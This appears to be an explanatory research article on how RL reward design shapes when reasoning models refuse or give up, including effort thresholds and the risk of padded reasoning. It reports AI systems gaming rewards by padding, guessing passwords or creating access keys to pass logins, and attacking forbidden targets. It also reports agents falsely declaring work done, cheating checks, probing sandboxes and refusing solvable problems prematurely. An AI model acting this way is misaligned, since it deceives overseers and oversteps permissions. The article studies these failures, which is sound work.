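# Rewarding Effort Before a Model Gives Up, and the Risk of Padded Reasoning

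## Giving up, reasoning traces and the effort threshold

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before giving a final answer. Researchers call this written work the reasoning trace. Developers teach these models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some problems are too hard for the model, and others have no answer as posed. A useful model would admit in both cases that it can't give an answer, but models seldom do this unless training rewards it.

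If every admission of "I can't solve this" gets the same reward, the model can get it without trying. A designer could instead reward only admissions that come after a set amount of visible work, but the model may then learn to write more without trying any harder.

A refusal, in this setting, is a response in which the model ends by stating that it cannot solve the problem or that the problem has no answer as posed. Researchers also call this abstention. "Refusal" more often describes a chatbot declining a harmful request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that developers traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether safety policy allowed the prompt, and that for GPT-5 the company moved to judging the safety of the output instead. A model that declines for safety reasons could usually have answered, and whether it was right to decline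 depends on a policy. When a model declines because of inability, whether it was right depends on whether it could have solved the problem. A published "refusal rate" may measure either kind of refusal.

### Training with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can be used wherever a program can check the final answer, as with a maths problem whose result is known or a logic puzzle with one solution. The model samples several responses to the same problem, which differ because each token is chosen with some randomness. A checker then compares each final answer with the reference and assigns a numerical reward. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but the update changes the probability of every token in the response, including those in the reasoning trace. Text that precedes a rewarded answer therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it helped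 produce that answer.

Many of the experiments on refusal use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against the others in its group. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, give the central quantity, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective also keeps the model close to a reference copy and averages over the tokens of each response. This averaging can itself affect response length.

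A group of four responses to one problem might contain one correct answer, one refusal and two wrong answers. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training therefore discourages the honest refusal as much as each wrong answer.

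Averaged over many problems, a guess with probability p of being right earns p, and a refusal earns 0. Even a one-in-fifty guess therefore scores better than refusing, and a hopeless guess scores no worse. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) make this point in *Honesty over Accuracy* and test whether instructions can stop the guessing. They told 11 frontier models in the prompt that wrong answers carried a penalty of up to 100 points and that abstaining was allowed. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. These were finished models with different training histories, so the test cannot isolate the reward as the cause, but it suggests that a warning in the prompt is a weak substitute for changing the training.

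### The three-way reward

The obvious repair is to separate refusals from errors. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns r, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. A model that answers with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)λ. Refusing pays when r is larger than that, and collecting the terms in p gives the break-even confidence:

p = (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

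A model earns more by answering than by refusing only when its confidence is above this break-even value. With λ = 1, the break-even is 0.5 when r = 0 and 0.7 when r = 0.4. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from giving it, so it should answer when r = 0 and refuse when r = 0.4.

When r is 0, the formula reduces to λ/(1 + λ), the version Mohamadi and colleagues use. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model would need to be 99% sure before answering. Evaluators use the same scheme to grade finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports correct minus incorrect answers on a test of factual knowledge, with abstentions scored as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong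 ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower but within the error bars, which is roughly what one would expect if half the extra answers were right.

The formula gives the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but training does not always end up there. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. This means r = 1 and λ = 0, so the break-even is 1 and a model could refuse every question and still collect the full reward. Instead, the model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2% of questions in one benchmark and 27.5% in another. The paper's explanation is that the model collects the reward with the least change in behaviour by keeping the answers it was already confident about and expressing doubt on the rest. In *TruthRL* and later experiments, the choice of r and λ shifts the balance between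 lost answers and avoided errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a moderate r.

In GRPO, a refusal's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. The table gives that advantage in four small groups, first with the 1/0 reward and then with a three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1.

| Group of four responses | Refusal's advantage, 1/0 reward | Refusal's advantage, three-way reward |
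|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one refusal, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| One correct, one refusal, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| One refusal, three wrong | none (all rewards equal) | +1.73 |
| Four refusals | none | none |

In the third group, the refusal gets as strong a push as the lone correct answer got in the earlier example. *TruthRL* (2025), which popularised this reward, calls groups with only wrong answers and refusals "pro-abstention", and groups with a refusal and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention". In training, refusals rose in the first kind of group and fell in the second. The "anti-abstention" label is slightly imprecise, because a refusal drops below the group's average only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, as the second row shows.

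A model can learn to give up on problems it might later have solved. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If it makes eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail, and training would then reinforce any refusal sampled alongside them. Refusing is the better choice at that stage, but with more training the model might have come to solve the problem reliably, and each refusal removes a chance to sample a correct answer and learn from it. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of only wrong answers and refusals dominated what its model learned about abstaining under the fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1, and calls the result abstention collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a model refuse every puzzle once they set λ to 20.

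The last row of the table shows why recovery can be hard. When every response in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are the same, so comparing them gives the algorithm no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this loss of signal mathematically and notes that several earlier projects had encountered it as an engineering obstacle, under names such as "abstention trap".

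### Paying only for refusals that follow effort

A flat r makes no distinction between a refusal after ten tokens and one after ten thousand. An effort threshold adds that distinction. Let e be some measure of effort, such as the number of tokens in the trace or the number of searches the model ran, and let k be the minimum the designer sets:

reward for a refusal = r if e ≥ k, and r₀ if e < k, with r₀ lower than r

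A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer −λ. The designer might set r₀ to 0, or to −λ so that a quick refusal receives the same penalty as a wrong answer.

The effort threshold is meant to discourage premature refusal, where a model gives up on a problem it could often have solved by trying. If quick refusals earn little reward, the model has to keep working, and some of its longer attempts may reach the right answer. Training can then reinforce that success, whereas the collapsed group of four refusals has no success to reinforce. Users also benefit, because "I tried four approaches and none worked" is more useful to them than an unexplained refusal. Stopping early remains a practical concern in current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice for cases where a turn ends before the work is done, although this problem is broader than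 refusal.

The rule's weakness is that e is only a stand-in for trying. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats it as intrinsic to current reinforcement learning, because almost no reward for a complex task is specified perfectly and stronger optimisation finds more of the gaps. Anthropic gives an example in which a small fraction of its computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen, with no adequate credentials in the prompt and no legitimate way forward. The honest response would have been to stop and report the missing password, but training favoured attempts that guessed common passwords or, in extreme cases, created new access keys to get past the login. When Anthropic built a separate test for the behaviour, every production Claude model it tried went looking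 for credentials in every run.

An effort threshold could encourage padding, which is text or actions that raise measured effort without improving the chance of a correct answer or a justified refusal. Say k is 2,000 tokens, r is 0.4 and r₀ is 0, and the model has run out of ideas by token 300. It samples four refusals, of 300, 900, 2,100 and 2,400 tokens. The two short ones earn 0 and the two long ones earn 0.4, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Suppose the 2,400-token response tried two new methods, while the 2,100-token one restated the problem six times and needlessly rechecked a sum. Both get the same advantage. Restating is easier to learn because it works on any problem and needs no new idea. The model won't necessarily learn to pad, but the rule does nothing to discourage it.

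### How developers reward admitted failure

OpenAI's clearest account of rewarding a model for admitting failure is in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. OpenAI reasons that, as with the 1/0 reward, successful attempts earn a high reward, so a model may learn to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick a fallible grader even when its own reasoning shows doubt. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not finish them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, the developers disabled the web browser, made it return errors, or removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

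The card compares the result with o3, the company's previous reasoning model:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses, chart questions without the chart | 9% | 87% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (share of cases calling for abstention that the model caught) | 53% | 44% |

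The largest falls are in tests that closely resemble the training settings. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of underspecified and unanswerable questions, the model gains nine points but still misses almost half. The two models differ in many ways besides this reward, so the table cannot show how much the reward contributed.

OpenAI describes rewarding the model for honestly admitting that it could not do a task, and mentions no minimum amount of prior work. A minimum was hardly necessary, because the developers had broken the tools or removed the image themselves and so knew that an admission was correct however quickly it came. The argument for an effort threshold applies to hard problems, where the designer doesn't know whether the model could succeed and uses effort as a substitute for that knowledge.

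OpenAI has also tried rewarding the admission separately from the work. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the company fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its response, listing the instructions it should have followed and how well it had followed them. A reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. One of the twelve evaluations used an impossible task, a script that had to run in essentially zero seconds.

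OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when a search tool was unavailable, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort. In another test, the models faced the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, some perhaps impossible, with an easier target planted outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases. The alternative to giving up in that test was a shortcut the model had no permission to take, and anyone designing a reward for persistence would have to account for that risk too.

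Anthropic's published figures mostly concern detection. During training of Mythos 5.1, a classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes because the model's final report contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. The classifier catches only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Rates are much higher on tasks with no legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell to 20% when the prompt warned against it. Anthropic still lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its automated behavioural audit, because models sometimes respond to them by looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

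## Measuring whether a model gives up too early or too late

An effort threshold reduces the reward for quick refusals, so it can help only a model that gives up too early. Other models keep working on problems they can't solve and then guess. The threshold makes these models even less likely to admit that they can't solve a problem. A designer therefore needs to know which fault a model has before choosing the reward, and the same model can have both faults on different problems.

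*BAGEN* (2026) examines whether agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, can predict that a task will exceed their budget. It calls stopping a run that would have succeeded a "false abort" and continuing a run that would fail a "false continue". Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted failure saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and also had the highest rate of false aborts, at 6.6%.

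### Refusing too late

Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 frontier models about penalties for wrong answers, but the models seldom abstained, and how often they did depended on the subject. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of answers wrong. Graduate-level science questions were much harder for the models, and on these GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.91% with no stated penalty to 20.76% with a penalty of 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident, so GPT-4o still answered far too often. In one maths example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its working that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

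A prompt can also make a model abstain often without making it account for the payoffs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. The prompt offered t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

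With the extra line, these models went from answering too often to abstaining too often. Without it, all 12 scored worse at t = 0.75 than if they had always abstained. With it, they answered only 7% of questions at t = 0.5. Moon compared this with an outside rule that released an answer only when the model's own assessment of it, corrected against labelled data, exceeded t. Under that rule, the models answered 46% of the same questions and got 71% of those right. The rule benefited from labels from the same question set, and it did worse in one test on unfamiliar questions. Still, the gap suggests that the models were declining many questions worth attempting.

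Training changes this behaviour much more than prompting does. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. They set r to 0, varied λ and kept almost everything else the same.

| Penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Almost no refusals, about 15% wrong answers |
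| 1, 2 and 5 | 50%, 67% and 83% | Refused 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 91% | Refused about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones, under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 95% | Refused everything |

Around step 80 of 312, the λ = 10 model was refusing 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it was refusing 10%. Anyone who measured it only at step 80 would have found severe premature refusal and might have added an effort threshold to fix a problem that mostly went away with further training. Refusal rates are therefore worth measuring at several points in training.

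The λ = 20 model never recovered, although a better policy than refusing everything was available even under its harsh penalty. The λ = 10 model was right more than 99% of the time when it chose to answer, and it would have earned an average of 0.559 per puzzle under a penalty of 20, compared with 0 for refusing everything.

In another of their experiments, on medical questions, a similar refusal rate was reasonable. The model trained with λ = 10 refused 99.6% of the time. The break-even confidence was again 91%, but even the most selective of the other medical models was right on only 87% of the questions it chose to answer, so refusing nearly everything was close to the best this model could do under that reward. We can't distinguish these two cases by the refusal rate alone.

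Agents also carry on when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The second task in each pair differs from the first by one change that makes it wrong to carry out, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. Declining and asking for clarification both counted as abstaining. The 17 models tested averaged 80.6% on tasks they should carry out and 59.1% on tasks they should abstain from. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

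Some of these obstacles appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool result and went ahead anyway. Requiring a minimum number of searches would not have helped in those cases, because the agent had already searched enough.

### Refusing too early

Even a very small fixed reward for refusing can make a model refuse far too early. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and combining several passages. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal a fixed value r. They ran this training on both the original model and a copy that had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

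| Refusal reward r | Original model: refused | Original model: correct | With worked examples: refused | With worked examples: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.40 | – | – | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

With no penalty for errors, a reward of 0.05 for refusing justifies a refusal only when the model would be right less than one time in twenty. The original model could learn to answer about half the questions correctly, as the first row shows, but with r = 0.05 it refused instead, for about a tenth of the reward.

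Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a refusal is much easier than carrying out a search of several steps. They did not isolate the cause of the collapse, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why such a small reward was enough. Their groups had 16 responses. Suppose that early in training, one group contains 15 wrong answers and one refusal. The mean reward is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16, so the refusal's advantage is:

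(r − r/16) / (r√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

The r cancels out. In a group with no correct answer, a refusal worth 0.05 gets the same push as one worth 0.80. The size of r matters only once a correct answer appears in the group, and a model that has learned to refuse nearly every time will rarely produce one. (Their training also rewarded good citations, which this calculation leaves out.)

Before any reinforcement learning, the copy with worked examples already answered 53.0% of questions correctly and never refused. Most of its groups would have contained several correct answers, which would put a refusal's reward of 0.20 below the group average. There were also few refusals to reinforce. This explanation is an inference, and confirming it would require a record of what the groups contained during training. If it is right, worked examples are another way to prevent early collapse, without any minimum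 on effort.

Some premature refusals remained even with the worked examples. Between r = 0 and r = 0.20, the refusal rate rose by 22.7 points and the share of correct answers fell by 6.4 points. Roughly speaking, more than a quarter of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer.

Agents that give up early often end their turn with the work unfinished instead of explicitly refusing, and sometimes they report that it is done. One experiment tested how the apparent size of a job affects this, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that writes no reasoning trace. In a Python project, the model had to add a check that blocks any commit (a saved change) while the code contains type errors, fix any errors that came up, and then commit. The experimenters planted 10, 51 or 258 errors and ran each version 100 times.

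| Errors in the project | Runs that quit without committing | Share of those with no repair at all | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 2% | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 78% | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 93% | 17 |

They then added a sentence about grading to the 258-error version. The model began a repair and checked it with the type checker in 1 of 100 runs when the prompt promised credit only for a complete fix, and in 41 when the prompt promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed. Nobody graded the runs or gave any reward. The model cheated to get around the check in 12 runs in each condition.

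The model was evidently able to start the repair, so inability doesn't explain most of the quits. It is less clear that quitting was the wrong choice under all-or-nothing grading, because the full repair needed more than the 100 steps allowed in each run. By quitting, the model gave up partial progress. In some runs it also described the blocked commit as proof that the job was done. A reward for honest refusals would not cover that behaviour, with or without an effort threshold.

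Stopping with work left over is common in larger tests too. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated business tasks of increasing size. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, they counted those that completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of the tool allowance. The share was 2.4% for the smallest tasks and 54.0% for the largest.

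*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 71% of them, the agent declared the case finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. A minimum-effort rule would therefore suit Gemini 3.7 Flash much better than Inkling.

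An unused budget doesn't prove that more work would have succeeded. *BABA-Bench* attributes most incomplete cases to agents not finding the right route, which extra steps may not fix. In *SkillHorizon*, among runs that had already hit a failure, a larger tool allowance raised the share of completed goals from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest.

People who work with agents have suggested several reasons for early stopping, based on observations without measured rates. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, by Fu, describes agents that wrote a couple of easy tests for their own code and declared the task done as soon as those passed. Fu thinks the models were guessing how someone would grade them and doing just enough to pass. In Fu's experience, forcing the agent to continue in a loop helped a lot, as did better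 training examples.

Another researcher, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long tasks, saw them stop for unconvincing reasons despite clear instructions to carry on until they had met a stated condition. The researcher proposed several causes:

- Penalties on length during training may have taught the models to finish quickly.
- Some training setups may have ended the task when the model ran out of room for text, so that wrapping up early paid off.
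- Training against endless loops may have spread to anything that resembles being stuck.
- When several copies of a model share notes, one copy may write that the project is complete and the others may believe it.

Statistics could also explain why models stop too early, since a mistaken decision to stop ends the run, while a mistaken decision to continue can be corrected at the next step. An agent with a 2% chance of wrongly stopping at each decision point will end 64% of its runs early on a task with 50 such points. The researcher doubted that this was the main cause, because the models kept stopping early even when told to be very thorough and never seemed to continue for too long.

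Others who replied had seen the same thing. One user of Opus 4.6 signed off with "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to start a job it had only proposed. Another reply blamed training tasks in which only part of the requested work is checked, and a third suggested that the models were imitating how written accounts usually end. These impressions conflict and come from a few users of older models, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test.

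### Crossing solve rates with refusals

To tell a premature refusal from a justified one, a designer needs to know how the model would have done if it had answered. Mohamadi and colleagues estimated this with their λ = 0 model, which almost never refuses. The model they trained with λ = 1 refused 154 of 2,538 competition maths problems in at least half of its attempts at each. The λ = 0 model was right 33.6% of the time on those 154, compared with 88.5% on the full set. The λ = 1 model therefore tended to refuse harder problems, but about a third of attempts at them would have succeeded.

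With λ = 10, the model refused 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model was right on 75.2% of these. Refusing makes sense if the break-even confidence is 91%, but a user who would accept 75% accuracy would call many of these refusals premature. The break-even confidence should therefore reflect how harmful errors and refusals are in use, which may differ from the values the designer used in training.

Averages over a whole set can also hide bad individual cases. The λ = 0 model solved one of the logic puzzles in every attempt, while the λ = 10 model refused it 72% of the time, which is premature at any penalty. The wording of the refusals doesn't help identify such cases. Of 44 refusals that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, in phrases such as "This is taking too long". The patterns were similar whether the refusal had avoided an error or thrown away a likely correct answer.

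The same comparison works for any model and any set of problems with known answers:

1. Pick problems that the model did not see in training. Set aside any that have no answer, since a refusal is always right there.
2. Tell the model that it must answer, and sample each problem many times. The share of correct answers is the problem's solve rate.
3. Allow refusals, sample again with the same token or tool limit, and record how often the model refuses each problem.
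4. Group the problems by solve rate and compare the refusal rates with the break-even confidence.

The second step needs many samples. If a model fails 16 times out of 16, its true solve rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). With 64 failures out of 64, the upper limit falls to about 5%. If the model ignores the instruction to answer, evaluators can instead test an earlier version that never learned to refuse, although its abilities may differ. For agents, evaluators can restart a run from the point where the agent stopped, tell it to continue, and see whether it finishes.

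The table below uses invented numbers for two models on the same 1,000 problems, with one response per problem. Both models have the same solve rates. We set λ = 1 and r = 0, so the break-even confidence is 50%.

| Solve rate when the model must answer (invented) | Problems | Refusals, model A | Refusals, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% (average 5%) | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| 20–80% (average 50%) | 200 | 60 | 16 |
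| 80–100% (average 95%) | 400 | 120 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

Both models refuse 30% of the time. In the bottom band, model A prematurely refuses 120 of the 400 problems that it could nearly always solve, and loses about 114 correct answers. Model B refuses 4 and loses about 4. In the top band, model A answers too often. It attempts 280 of the 400 nearly hopeless problems and gets about 266 wrong, while model B attempts 120 and gets about 114 wrong. The middle band is close to break-even, so answering or refusing makes little difference on average.

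These estimates assume that a refused attempt would have been correct as often as a typical one. But a model may refuse mainly when an attempt is going badly, in which case refusing loses fewer correct answers than estimated.

Model A has both faults. An effort threshold might recover some of its 114 lost answers, but it would not fix the 266 errors, which need a larger λ or r. For model B, a threshold could recover at most about 4 correct answers, and it would push the model to lengthen 280 justified refusals or replace them with guesses.

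## Checking whether more effort makes a refusal more accurate

An effort threshold is based on the assumption that refusals are more often right when they follow more work. Whether this is true depends on what the work can reveal. A failed search is some evidence that the information isn't there, but rereading a question with a missing number adds little to the first reading.

### When failed searches justify giving up

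*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) provides the best argument for a minimum. It models an agent that can't finish a task because it lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager would accept. The agent can search old records, which may not contain the information, or ask the manager, who always answers correctly but isn't always available.

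Let h be the chance that the records hold the information, and f the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After j failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

q(j) = h × f × (1 − f)^j / (1 − h + h × (1 − f)^j)

The numerator is the chance that the information is there, the first j searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first j searches fail, whether or not the information is there. Each failure lowers q, so eventually asking becomes the better choice. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work to do can act optimally by searching until it has failed a set number of times and then asking.

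In their example, h is 0.6 and f is 0.5. A search costs 0.1, an answer from the manager costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. There is also a fee for interrupting the manager. In the table below, the middle columns are calculated from the formula, and the last column gives the highest fee at which the agent should ask the manager instead of searching again.

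| Failed searches so far | Chance the records hold the information | Chance the next search succeeds | Highest fee at which to ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 16% | 7.9% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 93.07 |

The agent should ask after one failure if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent that has already asked may keep searching until the manager is free. Success would then save the answer's cost of 1 and an average wait costing 2, so a search is worth its cost of 0.1 only if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The agent therefore stops after five failures.

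The same reasoning supports requiring a minimum number of searches before the agent refuses. After four failed searches, the chance that the records hold the information has fallen from 60% to about 9%, so an agent that then reports "I couldn't find it" has much better grounds than one that never looked. Refusing also leaves the user without an answer, whereas asking always produces one in this example, so even more searching might be justified before a refusal.

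However, the theorem counts failed searches, each with its own chance of success. The numbers in the table would not change if the model wrote more text between searches or repeated a query that is bound to return the same results.

The right number of failures also varies from task to task. If h were 10% instead of 60%, the same equations would imply that an agent facing a fee of 8 should ask at once, not after three failures. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows h and f, or has estimates of them. They also tested fixed rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks that shared one person's attention. On average, searching once before asking cost 43.1% more than the optimal policy, while never searching cost 30.9% more, so a badly chosen minimum can be worse than no minimum.

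Real agents seldom use their failures in this way. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that needed two linked facts, along with a search tool that the researchers could break. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. Success with the broken tool rose for every model when the researchers added a rule that forced an agent to answer after it had judged five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of 284 such questions correctly with the rule, compared with one without it.

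These agents answered from memory instead of refusing, so the experiment doesn't measure whether refusals were accurate. It does distinguish how useful failed attempts are from how many there are. When the researchers doubled a stated limit of eight actions, the smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches with the broken tool but were no more successful. An effort threshold discourages stopping before k, but it doesn't set an upper limit like the one that made these agents stop.

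Some agents stop searching too early. On the harder shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 runs, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when the best one was on a later page. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent looking for mutations in one gene linked to a protein build-up in the brain. The agent found no match on the first page of results and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have tried synonyms or looked up the condition in a genetics catalogue first.

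An agent forced to continue doesn't always invent a result. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an outside loop pushed agents to keep working after they had tried to stop, and one run still kept its original baseline as the answer. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a justified negative result can survive extra search.

### When more work makes refusals worse

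One round of searching can improve a model's refusals, but further rounds can undo some of the gain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 about features too new to be in the searchable copy of its wiki. Some models were tested with thinking both on and off, making 40 configurations. Compared with no search, retrieving five passages once significantly raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of the 40. When the models could request up to two more rounds, the rate fell significantly in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

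Turning on thinking did not help either. Without retrieval, it significantly lowered correct refusals in 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison and raised them in none. The models more often stated that the item in the question did not exist, when they only had no record of it. This result changes if such denials count as refusals, but the retrieval results hold.

In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 889 questions that had no valid answer. Each question chained several facts together, and one link was broken by a false premise, an unknowable fact or a missing detail. The models answered first without search and then with up to eight searches, with their thinking modes off both times. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason.

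| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Correct refusals overturned | Failures rescued | Ran out of searches without replying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 20.4% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 42.9% | 6.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 7.5% | 54.8% |

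Across all ten models, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without it and corrected 4.2% to 16.9% of the cases that had failed. Xie and colleagues ran each question once in each mode, so some of these outcomes might have changed anyway. The overall rate of correct refusals is a safer measure, and it fell with search in nine of the ten models.

Some overturned refusals ended in no answer rather than a wrong one. Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches without replying in more than half of its runs, and its rate of made-up answers fell from 47.2% to 26.1%. The benchmark has no answerable questions, so it can't show how many correct answers the same searches would have added on questions that can be answered.

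Even so, lack of effort was often not the problem. Each model searched again in between 11.6% and 57.9% of the runs where enough evidence for a refusal had already appeared. When models did refuse, they usually gave the right reason. Requiring more searches would delay these refusals and give the model more chances to persuade itself not to refuse.

Coding agents face a similar decision when someone reports a bug that is no longer there. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026). The right response was to leave the working code alone, although agents could add tests or documentation. GPT-5.4 mini responded correctly in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Each figure has a margin of about seven points, so the rise could be noise. The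 paper's main results give the same model 60.5% at extra high effort, which is lower than the 61.5% at low effort.

The instructions made much more difference. With instructions to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was gone, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose to 88.5%. Requiring the same reproduction step without mentioning the option of making no changes had the opposite effect, lowering the rate to 47.5%.

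However, the better prompt also raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini left code alone that still needed repair after a faulty fix, from 77.3% to 93.6% of such code.

Gloaguen and colleagues also looked at what another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did before it abstained or edited. It had checked the project's change history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly abstained and 31.4% of the others. It had reproduced the bug before editing in 49.2% of the runs where it correctly abstained and 30.0% of the others. These are correlations, but they suggest that making a specific check matters more than the amount of reasoning.

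### Refusing as soon as the gap is visible

If more reasoning made refusals better founded, training a model to reason less should make them worse. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested such training on four small models. Their SURE reward penalises whatever the model writes after it first notices that information is missing. If the trace has n sentences and sentence m is the first to mention the gap, the reward is:

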